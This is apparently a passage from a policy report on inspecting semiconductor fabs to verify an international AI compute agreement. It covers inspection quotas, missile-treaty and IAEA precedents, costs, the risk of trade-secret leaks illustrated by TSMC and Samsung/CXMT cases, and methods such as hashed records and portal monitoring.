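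How strictly Washington will enforce the ban on upgrades is unclear. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are raising spending on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. Samsung says it is modernising in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026). But American officials have held up the equipment that SK Hynix wants for an expansion at Dalian. The company's American subsidiary has met them nearly ten times since late August, and in early November it was still negotiating the 2027 licence for routine upkeep.

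No public evidence shows that any of these plants makes logic dies for advanced AI chips or finished HBM. Wuxi is the strongest candidate for the list because it makes DRAM, and an HBM stack consists of DRAM dies. But those dies need vertical connections through the silicon, and a plant needs special equipment to make the connections and stack the dies. An occasional check that Wuxi had no such equipment would probably be enough. There is less reason to inspect the NAND plants, and Nanjing would matter only if TSMC installed much more advanced equipment there.

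Listing the foreign-owned plants fully could do harm. If four of them joined the six Chinese sites, a fixed quota of 20 inspections would allow an average of 2 visits per site instead of 3.3. With visits spread evenly, 8 of the 20 would go to plants that almost certainly don't make AI chips. Beijing could present the longer list as generous access while SMIC received fewer inspections.

Counting the plants as Korean and Taiwanese based on ownership would be even stranger, since Chinese inspectors would then use their foreign inspections to visit factories in China. A separate list would work better, with one light check a year that did not count against anyone's quota.

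Seoul might still worry about how Washington would use the results. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that American policy already imposes heavy commercial burdens on Korean chipmakers and that Beijing is exploiting their unease. If SK Hynix could lose its next licence over an inspector's finding, it would have reason to resist even a light check.

### Sharing out the visits

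An inspection quota is the number of inspections a party may carry out, or must accept, in a year. The quota could take several forms with 12 sites outside China and 6 inside, as in the possible list. The split of world output, 95% outside China and 5% inside, is only illustrative, because there are no good public figures for China's share.

| Rule | Outside China | Inside China | Chance that a given plant gets a visit in a given month |
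|---|---|---|---|
| Four visits per site | 48 visits | 24 visits | 33% outside, 33% inside |
| Equal quota of 20 | 20 visits, or 1.7 per site | 20 visits, or 3.3 per site | 14% outside, 28% inside |
| 40 visits shared by output | 38 visits, or 3.2 per site | 2 visits, or 0.3 per site | 26% outside, 3% inside |
| 40 visits: one per site, the rest by output | 33 visits, or 2.8 per site | 7 visits, or 1.2 per site | 23% outside, 10% inside |

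The last column assumes that inspectors choose plants and months at random and never visit a plant twice in the same month. Under an equal quota, for example, 20 visits cover 20 of the 144 plant-months outside China (12 plants times 12 months), or 14%. That is roughly the chance of catching a diversion that leaves visible traces for only a month, if inspectors who visit during that month always notice it.

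Sharing visits by output sends inspectors where the chips are made, but it leaves each Chinese plant with one visit every three years, and these are the plants the rest of the world knows least about. The result does not depend much on the 5% figure. If China made 15% of the world's AI chips, its plants would still get only 6 of the 40 visits. China has a third of the plants, so it would have to make a third of the world's output before each of its plants received as many visits as plants elsewhere.

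The equal quota has the opposite effect. China's plants would each receive twice as many visits as plants elsewhere, although they make far fewer chips. China could complain about the number of visits per site, and the United States could answer that the totals were identical. China's inspectors could also get more out of 20 visits than the averages suggest by concentrating on HBM and packaging plants and mostly skipping the logic fabs.

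For a total of 40 inspections a year, the best of these rules seems to be guaranteeing every site one visit and sharing out the rest by output, though one visit is very little for a plant that nobody has much confidence in. Four visits per site would be better if the parties could accept 72 inspections, but each plant would still have no visit in two-thirds of the months. Inspectors would need records or instruments that covered the time between visits, because visits alone would catch a short diversion only by luck.

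### Quotas in the missile treaties

In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to equal inspection quotas, although the Soviet Union had roughly 130 listed sites and the United States about 30. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. At 20 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average Soviet site about once every six and a half years and the average American site about once every year and a half.

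New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also gave each side the same quota of 18 inspections a year, up to 10 at bases with deployed weapons and up to 8 at other sites. Like the INF Treaty, it did not adjust the total for the number of sites.

The inspection systems under both treaties appear to have worked, as Baker found no known major failure to detect violations under either. This is encouraging for an equal quota of fab inspections, because it suggests that two rivals can accept very different numbers of visits per site if the total is the same.

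However, missiles are easier to inspect this way than chips. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so a single banned missile in the wrong place could prove a violation. New START limited numbers, but each missile had a unique identifier, and inspectors could compare the missiles at a base with what Russia or the United States had declared. Chips leave a fab within weeks, so an inspector who visits in March can check March's stock but learns little about the chips that left in January, unless the plant kept records that it could not secretly change. The missile treaties are therefore stronger evidence that equal quotas work politically than that rare visits work for counting chips.

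The INF Treaty's inspection quotas shrank as the two sides destroyed their missiles. A quota for fabs would need to grow, at least while companies keep opening new ones.

The INF Treaty's limit on inspections per host country would transfer well. American missiles were based in several allied countries, and neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota in any one of them. With a quota of 20, China could make at most 10 inspections a year in Taiwan. Spreading the 20 evenly over the 12 sites would put about 8 there, so the limit would allow normal monitoring while preventing China from using nearly its whole quota in Taiwan.

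New START also shows how a quota can fail. The United States and Russia suspended inspections when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty. The IAEA, however, kept inspecting through the pandemic, as Baker notes. This is a modest reason to give the quota to a standing international body rather than to two governments that can both withdraw their inspectors.

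### Inspectors and money

No one has published a staffing plan for fab inspections, so any estimate has to draw on nuclear and missile inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to figures Baker collected. Four visits a year to each of 18 chip sites would total 72, about 2.5% of that number.

Some visits take much more work than others. At a large nuclear plant, a full check of the inventory can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. For a team of 10, that is 70 to 140 inspector-days. If fab visits took as much work, 72 of them would need about 5,000 to 10,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector could spend 100 days a year inside plants, the regime would need 50 to 100 inspectors. With two quotas of 20 visits each, it would need 28 to 56.

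Short visits would need far fewer people. An INF short-notice inspection involved at most 10 inspectors and normally lasted no more than a day. Forty visits of that size would take 400 inspector-days, which is a year of fieldwork for four people on the same assumption, though the inspectors would have to travel in larger teams.

Sampling would help to keep visits short. Baker adapts a formula for the number of items that inspectors need to check at random: about ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*), where *N* is the number of items present, *M* is the number that break the rules and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one. Suppose a packaging plant has 90,000 chips in stock and has mislabelled 1,000 of them to hide that they are AI chips. For a 90% chance of finding one, inspectors would have to check only about 206 chips, provided that they could tell an AI chip from another product each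 time. Sampling cannot find chips that have already left the plant.

Permanent monitoring would be the most labour-intensive option. The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants to continuously check what left through its exits, an early form of portal monitoring. Thirty inspectors at each of 18 chip sites would total 540.

If each inspector costs $300,000 a year, including travel and support, a team of 50 to 100 would cost $15 million to $30 million a year, and 540 resident inspectors would cost about $160 million. The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year on its whole inspection system around 2020. The inspectors would cost little compared with what the chip industry invests, since TSMC alone planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

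Interrupting production would cost much more than employing the inspectors. Baker estimated that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be at most ten times those of nuclear inspections, and possibly lower, but the estimate mainly concerned data centres. Baker assumed that inspectors could verify a fab's output without stopping production, for example by monitoring what enters and leaves its machines, and cautioned that costs could otherwise be much higher. Nuclear plants, by contrast, usually shut down for a full inventory.

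TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion, or about $440 million a day. If inspections stopped a tenth of its production for one day, the company would lose about $44 million in sales, more than the team of 100 inspectors would cost in a year.

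## What chipmakers risk by admitting inspectors

The cost of a leaked secret is much harder for a company to estimate than the cost of a day's lost production, and the leak may not come to light for years. Governments that negotiated nuclear inspections also worried about leaks, and Baker lists commercial secrets and the competitiveness of national industries among the pressures on those talks. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the downsides of their proposal. The damage from a leak would depend on what an inspector could find in the fab.

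### What a visitor could learn

A visitor walking through a modern fab learns little. Wafers travel in sealed pods on overhead rails between enclosed machines. The visitor can read the model names, count the machines and notice whether some are idle. Nearly all other information is on computers. Production records show when each batch started, which machines it went through and how many good dies came out. Engineering data include machine settings, experimental results and the customers' design files.

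The ranking below is a judgement about how much time or money each kind of information would save a rival.

| Rank | Information | Where it shows | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process recipes, including machine settings | Engineering data | Years of trial and error |
| 2 | Order of the steps | Engineering data; partly in production records | A plan for a production line, without the settings |
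| 3 | Customers' designs | Engineering data | An early look at a competing chip |
| 4 | Yield (the share of dies that work) | Production records | The maker's costs and technical problems |
| 5 | Customers' order volumes | Production records; perhaps shipping labels | A forecast of the customer's sales |
| 6 | Capacity in use | Production records; a rough guess on a walk | A better idea of when to expand or change prices |
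| 7 | Models and numbers of machines | A walk through the plant | A shopping list and a ceiling on output |
| 8 | Expansion plans | Production planning records; building work shows on a walk | Little, since companies announce most of them |

The top three are mainly in engineering data, which an inspector who only counts chips would not need. Customers' designs also lose some of their value once the chip is on sale, because a competitor can buy one and take it apart.

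The ranking would be different in China. The model names on a fab's machines, which rank seventh in Tainan, might rank first in Shenzhen, because SMIC and the fabs linked to Huawei work under American export controls. An American inspector who read those names could learn which suppliers to cut off.

### Why yield and capacity matter

An inspector needs production records to count chips, and those records contain yields. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 60,000 dies. The inspector finds that 42,000 good dies left the plant and 18,000 went to scrap. All the dies are accounted for, but the inspector now knows that the yield is 70%. Inspectors have to check the scrap, so they can't easily do an honest count without learning the yield or something close to it.

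Yield largely determines what a chip costs to make. If each wafer costs $18,000 to process, a fab with 42 good dies per wafer spends about $430 on each die, while a rival with 30 good dies spends $600. A customer who knew the $430 figure would know how far the fab could cut its price. The rival would know how far behind it was, and would learn from a sudden fall in the other fab's yield that a new process was in trouble.

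Capacity figures are most sensitive in memory, where prices swing with supply. A buyer who knew that a tenth of SK Hynix's lines were idle could hold out for a discount. If Samsung knew that the lines were full, it could charge more. Competition law gives memory makers another reason to be careful about sharing such figures, since Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. An inspectorate would hold current figures from all three HBM makers, and a leak could help them coordinate prices even if no Chinese company saw the data.

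### The TSMC leaks

The best-documented recent theft from TSMC benefited a supplier from a friendly country. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. From 2023 to 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential data on TSMC's 2 nm process, including its etching equipment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron wanted to supply more of the machines for TSMC's advanced lines.

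香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reported that colleagues opened files on their work laptops and Chen photographed the screens with a phone. Another engineer, who had no permission to use the database, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's login. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025, almost two years after the leak began.

Prosecutors charged Chen and two serving engineers that August with offences including stealing trade secrets. They later charged the engineer who had borrowed the login, Tokyo Electron's subsidiary and one of its employees. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the three engineers to six, three and two years. The Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), though it could avoid the fine by paying TSMC and the treasury the same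 amount in total. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July.

*Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) reports that the judge found Chen mainly wanted to improve his performance at work. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the theft. The case is therefore weak evidence about government spying, but it shows how much information an ordinary employee can collect with a phone and help from old friends.

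In a newer case, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted a former TSMC deputy manager on 20 July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 documents to help set up a chip materials analysis company in China. They are seeking a seven-year prison sentence. TSMC discovered the copying and recovered all the documents, according to *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026). Accounts differ on how many people prosecutors charged. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) puts the number at four. No verdict had been reported by early December.

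### Samsung, SK Hynix and CXMT

The Korean prosecutions matter more for inspections because the alleged beneficiary, CXMT, is on the list of possible sites. In September 2016, a Samsung engineer who was about to leave for CXMT copied details of Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process by hand onto 12 notebook pages, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026). Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) developing the process. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (Yang, 2025) reported that the notes covered hundreds of steps, including their order, the equipment used and how to improve yields. After the engineer arrived, CXMT quickly completed its own 615-step recipe.

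Another former Samsung employee, Jeon, handled equipment investment for CXMT. Jeon testified that CXMT's decision in 2018 to order all the machines for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won, made sense only if it already had a proven recipe. Jeon also told the court that CXMT's leaders had planned from the start to obtain Samsung's recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* (2026). But Jeon was appealing a seven-year sentence at the time and had reason to cooperate. The appeal court cut the sentence to five years in October 2026, according to *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026).

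Other cases are less settled. Kim, who had led CXMT's first development team, was sentenced to six years on appeal, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not ruled separately on each offence. Prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had indicted ten people. Most of the defendants deny knowing the recipe was stolen and say former Samsung engineers pooled their own experience. The engineer who allegedly copied the notes is still in China and is wanted by Interpol.

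Prosecutors say that CXMT also obtained SK Hynix technology through a supplier, and that the stolen processes provided a foundation for its work on HBM. If they are right, leaks matter to the compute agreement as well as to the companies, because a recipe leaked during an inspection could increase the output that inspectors were there to limit.

Investigators discovered the Samsung leak only in 2022, about six years after the copying, when they found photographs of the recipe in a presentation file on a server they had seized in another case. Heavy penalties may deter some thieves, but they would not restore Samsung's lead.

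A smaller SK Hynix case shows how hard it is to decide in advance what to hide. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee who leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for work in China, including at Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). The files included information on hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly that memory makers are now developing for HBM. The court held that whether this counted as advanced technology depended on its status at the time of the leak (서울신문, 2026, *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량*). A treaty's list of protected secrets would have a similar problem, because inspectors could legitimately see something ordinary this year that turned out to be valuable three years later.

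The cases have also made inspections harder to defend politically. *'수십조원 피해' 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% "처벌 강화해야"* (유, 2026) reports that about 90% of South Koreans want tougher punishment for technology leaks. A government that invited Chinese officials into Samsung's plants would have to justify that decision to those voters.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron's dispute shows how hard it can be to hold a state-backed company responsible. In 2016 Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-funded chipmaker, hired the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC to develop DRAM. UMC recruited employees from Micron's Taiwanese operation, and some brought confidential files with them.

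In 2018 American prosecutors charged UMC, Jinhua and three individuals with conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. UMC settled with Micron in 2021, and Jinhua did so in December 2023. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved that it had misappropriated the secrets.

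Washington had already crippled Jinhua's plans for mass production by cutting it off from American equipment in 2018. Micron can conclude from the case that a conviction is hard to get even when the defendant's partner admits theft, while Beijing can see it as evidence that Washington may punish a Chinese chipmaker years before a court clears it.

The people accused of taking secrets in these cases were employees with access to confidential data, or former employees whose friends had access. None was an inspector or a visitor on a tour. This suggests that letting someone tour a fab is much less risky than letting them read its engineering files, though some visitors may have taken secrets without being caught. The 12 handwritten pages also show that banning phones and memory sticks would not be enough if an inspector could read the recipes.

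### What the companies withheld in 2021

Chipmakers have already had to decide how much production data to give a friendly government. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Department of Commerce asked companies to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked chipmakers about their manufacturing generations, inventories, order backlogs and plans to expand, and about the three largest customers for each main product, including their names and shares of sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies did not cooperate.

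TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all replied by the deadline. TSMC said its answer disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly also left out customer details, and gave some figures by broad product category instead. Although the Commerce Department had allowed companies to mark answers as confidential, they did not want even American officials to have the customers' names and volumes.

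The department accepted this. In January 2022 it published combined findings from more than 150 responses, which showed, among other things, that the typical chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days'. It could measure the shortage without knowing who had ordered what. Inspectors under a compute agreement would need narrower categories that identified AI chips, but they might not need to know whose chips they were.

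The companies became more flexible when they had something to gain. In 2023 the US Commerce Department asked applicants for chip subsidies to submit financial models with expected yields, prices and capacity use. Korean companies and officials objected, but Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all went on to win subsidies. What each one disclosed is not public. The companies still seem likely to negotiate over yield and capacity data if offered enough money, at least with Washington, though Beijing could not expect the same treatment.

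### Customers and their contracts

TSMC makes chips for competing companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, and each has to trust TSMC to keep its plans from the other. The contracts are private, but such agreements usually forbid the manufacturer to show a customer's information to outsiders without the customer's consent, and commonly make an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

If TSMC voluntarily let inspectors see customer data, a customer could sue for breach of contract. TSMC would have a better defence if its own government had ordered it to comply, which gives the company a reason to prefer a binding law to a voluntary scheme. Even then, a customer could still argue that TSMC had shown inspectors more than the law required.

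Order volumes are also sensitive because news of them could move share prices. An inspector who noticed that Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, had halved its orders could trade on that information before Nvidia's investors found out, as could anyone the inspector told.

Customers would struggle to leave TSMC over inspections because it dominates advanced fabrication. They would have even less reason to leave if inspectors entered Samsung's and Intel's fabs on the same terms. Inspecting only TSMC would give its competitors a selling point, so TSMC might well accept inspections more readily if its rivals had them too.

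### Contamination and lost production

A visitor in a cleanroom suit adds little to the contamination risk from the staff who are there every day. People shed skin and fibres, and a particle far too small to see can ruin a die, but the sealed pods protect wafers for most of their journey through the fab. Opening a machine for inspection would be a bigger problem, because engineers would have to clean and test it before it could process wafers again, which can take hours or days. Some steps must also follow one another within a set time, so a delay at one machine can spoil wafers waiting for their next step.

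Two accidents at TSMC show how expensive a small mistake can be. In 2018 a computer virus spread through its fabs after staff connected a new machine to the network without first scanning its software. TSMC estimated at the time that the outbreak would cut its revenue for the quarter by about 3%. In 2019 a bad batch of a light-sensitive chemical forced it to scrap so many wafers that it lost about $550 million in revenue for the quarter. Visitors caused neither accident, but monitoring instruments attached to a fab's network could introduce a virus in the same way as the new machine.

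Counting at the packaging stage would reduce this risk, since most packaging work tolerates more dust than printing circuits on a wafer, but careless handling could still ruin finished chips.

### The outsiders who already enter fabs

Fabs need outsiders to operate. Engineers from equipment makers install, repair and adjust the machines, often for months at a time. Customers send staff to check quality, and auditors examine inventories and records. Chipmakers manage the risk with confidentiality agreements, escorts, camera bans and limits on where each visitor may go. Some fabs have admitted government officials too. The old equipment waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China came with American on-site reviews.

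A toolmaker's engineer may learn far more about a production step than a chip-counting inspector would need to know. The 2 nm leak showed that relationships with toolmakers carry risk, but it did not end them. In June 2026, after the convictions, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said that Tokyo Electron was still an excellent supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). TSMC evidently tolerates some leakage from companies whose machines it needs.

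A chipmaker does not need an inspector the way it needs a toolmaker. A toolmaker that steals may lose its best customer, and its employees may go to prison, as Chen Li-ming did. A treaty inspector might have legal immunity, and TSMC could not cancel the next visit just because the last one made it suspicious. The inspector's government might also own part of a rival, as Chinese state investors do in SMIC and CXMT. Even an honest inspector could come under pressure at home to describe what they saw in the plant.

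Beijing could make a similar complaint about American inspectors. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, according to press reports in 1999. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that a team sent to count chips at SMIC was also gathering information for the next round of export controls.

The theft cases suggest that inspections could also help rivals recruit a chipmaker's engineers. Limiting what inspectors see, the usual remedy, would not remove this danger. CXMT obtained Samsung's recipe by hiring people who knew it, offering at least twice their previous salary after tax and in some cases up to 3 billion won (about $2 million) in total. An inspector who visited the same plant several times a year would learn which engineers ran the important lines and perhaps which were unhappy. Those names could be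 more useful to a company trying to recruit them than anything visible on the factory floor.

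## Inspection methods that limit what inspectors learn

An inspector who never enters a plant cannot read its recipes or learn which engineers are unhappy, but may also be unable to count its chips. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that would prove a country's compliance may also make it less secure. Earlier inspection regimes managed the trade-off by limiting where inspectors could go and what their instruments could show. Some of those limits would work in a chip plant, but others relied on properties of missiles or uranium that chips don't share.

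### A ladder of access

Access has roughly six levels, from reading a company's reports to putting instruments on its machines. Baker covers most of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds ways to estimate a plant's capacity from its floor area and machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds interviews with employees and audits of stock. Much of the table below is judgement.

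| Access | What it verifies | What it misses | What it reveals | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company declarations | Nothing alone, but they put a claim on record | Whatever the company leaves out | Sites and monthly totals | Beijing, if SMIC's totals became public |
| Audits of shipping and purchase records | That different companies' papers agree | Goods that appear in no papers | Suppliers, customers and volumes | Chip designers |
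| Portal monitoring of wafers or packaged chips | How many AI chips leave by the known exits | Hidden exits and disguised chips | Output and its timing | Plant managers, if it delays shipments |
| Cameras and seals at chosen points | That nobody has touched stock or scrap between visits | Anything outside the camera's view | Movements of staff and goods | Workers and company security |
| Managed visits inside | That stock and layout match the declarations | Short diversions between visits | Equipment and some yields | Chipmakers, toolmakers and the host's security services |
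| Instruments on the production line | Nearly every wafer or chip the line processes | Machines without instruments | Throughput, yields and perhaps the order of steps | Chipmakers and toolmakers, very strongly |

Baker sketches a system that combines most of these methods, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Under this system, a government that wanted to hide and use many AI chips would have to get past at least five layers of checks, some at fabs and others at data centres.

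Five layers of verification provide less assurance if one trick can defeat several of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore look for largely independent layers, each able to verify compliance alone. They write about the use of AI chips, but the same standard makes sense for chip production. By that standard, a company's declarations and shipping records count as one layer, because the same managers could falsify both.

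### Records that a plant cannot rewrite

A declaration gives inspectors something to check later. According to Baker, Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

A plant could still rewrite its records before an inspector came. At some nuclear plants the IAEA prevents this with "mailbox" declarations, which the operator files regularly and cannot change afterwards. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the declarations with what they find.

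A chip plant could do something similar without handing over its data. Each night it would run its shipping records through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and send inspectors only the string. Changing one number in the file would produce a different string. On a visit in March, inspectors could ask for the records of 14 January, repeat the calculation and check whether the strings matched. If the plant hashed each shipment's record separately, it could show inspectors one record and keep the rest private. It would add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that nobody could work out the contents by trying likely values.

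Matching strings would prove that nobody had changed the record since 14 January, but the record could have been false from the start. To check whether it was, inspectors need to see some of the chips. Baker suggests that facilities hold AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them, because otherwise a manager could say that the chips an inspector asked for had just left. A three-day hold at a plant shipping 90,000 chips a month would keep 9,000 chips waiting. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $270 million, and financing them at 5% interest would cost about $13.5 million a year.

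Comparing several companies' records makes lying harder. SK Hynix's deliveries of HBM should match TSMC's receipts, so companies in both South Korea and Taiwan would have to cooperate to hide a false entry. Matching records would be weaker evidence in China, where CXMT, SMIC and SJ Semiconductor all answer to the same government.

Records of blank wafers are less useful because they give only a ceiling on how many AI chips a fab could make. The estimates Wasil and colleagues propose have the same weakness. Suppose an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns, exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. If each wafer needs 20 exposures, one machine can handle about 4,600 wafers a month, enough for about 190,000 good dies at 42 per wafer. But if only 11% of the wafers are for AI chips, the ceiling is nine times the true figure. SMIC makes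 its 7 nm-class dies with older machines that may expose the same layer several times, so its ceiling would be even less certain.

### Watching the exits at Votkinsk and Magna

Portal monitoring avoids part of the yield problem because inspectors count what leaves the plant and don't have to account for everything that went in, but they would have to watch every exit. At a packaging plant, any package that leaves in one piece could count as an AI chip, whether or not it works. The plant would crush failed packages before disposal, and inspectors would check the waste for whole chips without learning how many had failed.

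American and Soviet inspectors monitored one of each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah. They could watch the exits around the clock and patrol the fence but could not enter the plants, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history. The monitoring began in July 1988 and ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

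Votkinsk was the harder plant to monitor because it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The most useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 3.07 metres on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. American inspectors could X-ray the railcars to measure the missile inside, and eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened. This let them identify the missile without learning how the plant built it.

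The X-ray machine caused a serious dispute in March 1990. Soviet officials had not yet agreed that it was ready, and three missile railcars left the plant unscanned over American objections. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both governments spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. The machine was in use by the end of the month. Negotiators of a compute agreement should probably expect similar disputes over equipment, even if both governments want the inspections to work.

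The United States opened a plant in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors for reciprocity. The plant had made rocket motors for a banned American missile until 1987, so inspectors could learn less there than at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk. The Soviet inspectors checked cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod, and chose not to install an X-ray machine. Moscow evidently accepted equal inspection rights even though Magna was much less informative. Beijing has more reason to care which plants it can inspect, because it would learn almost nothing about TSMC's output from a minor American packaging plant.

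Chips are much harder to stop at a gate than missiles. Inspectors at Magna initially had to measure only cargo that might be at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. A standard pod of 25 wafers, which one person can carry, holds about 1,000 good logic dies. The 8,000 HBM stacks that 1,000 AI chips might need would fill less than a litre, not counting trays. Inspectors at Magna had to watch 400 to 500 vehicles a week, while thousands of people may leave a chip campus every day, any of whom could have HBM in a pocket. Chipmakers already screen staff for stolen goods and data, but inspectors would have to watch the guards too, because a government that wanted to cheat could tell the guards to let chips through.

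Finished chips are hard to tell apart from outside, but an X-ray machine at the exit could count the large dies and HBM stacks in each package. Packaging plants already use X-rays to look for bad connections. A sharp image would show a competitor how the package was laid out, so the machine would have to report only the two counts and delete the image.

Both sides would need to trust such a machine. The inspectors could bring several identical copies and let the host choose one to use and another to take apart. If the host found a hidden recorder in the copy it dismantled, it could refuse to use the rest. The inspectors could test the chosen machine with packages whose contents they knew.

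Bare wafers leaving a logic fab are easier to tell apart. A wafer for a leading AI chip may carry about 60 large dies, while a wafer for phones may carry around 600 small ones, a difference visible without a microscope. A camera that measured only the spacing of the dies could sort most wafers without recording the circuits. It would also flag large processors for servers and networks, and would miss AI chips split into many small dies.

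### How other regimes protected secrets inside plants

Cameras and seals can cover places that inspectors visit only occasionally. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, lists television cameras among the equipment inspectors could install at a monitored missile plant. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

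The safest places for cameras in a chip plant would be the loading docks and the scrap store, where they would show little about the manufacturing process. The logic fab could close each pod of AI wafers with a numbered seal, which an inspector would open at the packaging plant. An intact seal would show that nobody had removed a wafer on the way, but not that the fab had sealed every AI wafer it made.

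Inspectors who go inside need stricter limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere on the other's territory. These inspections use managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off displays and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected cheating.

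Many of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection methods would suit a chip packaging plant. Staff could cover the labels on machines and turn off the screens along a fixed route, and inspectors could choose which storage cabinets to open. The convention's yes-or-no chemical tests are hard to copy, though. They work because a listed chemical has a fixed structure that an instrument can compare with a library, whereas a library of AI chips would need a reference sample of every new design, and Huawei or Nvidia might not want to supply one. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no one has tested these rules against a real accusation.

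Uranium enrichment plants are a closer commercial comparison. They spin uranium gas in high-speed centrifuges, whose designs are among the operators' most valuable secrets. Operators wanted to keep inspectors out of the centrifuge halls, but a plant built to make reactor fuel could make weapons material if someone rearranged its pipes.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked on this problem from 1980 to 1983. Its members were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. They agreed on 4 to 12 unannounced inspections of the centrifuge halls a year for a plant of moderate size. The operator had to admit inspectors within two hours of a request, which gave it time to cover sensitive parts but not to hide major changes to the pipes.

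A fab can switch from phone chips to AI chips without changing its pipes or moving a machine. Workers load a different set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, and select another recipe on a computer. An inspector would therefore learn much less from a short-notice visit to a cleanroom than from one to a centrifuge hall. The project's members were also all Western partners. China did later accept IAEA inspections at an enrichment plant in Hanzhong, which suggests that it can tolerate foreign inspectors around sensitive commercial equipment. But the plant used Russian centrifuges, so the most valuable secrets there were Russia's.

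In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges without a full view of the machines.

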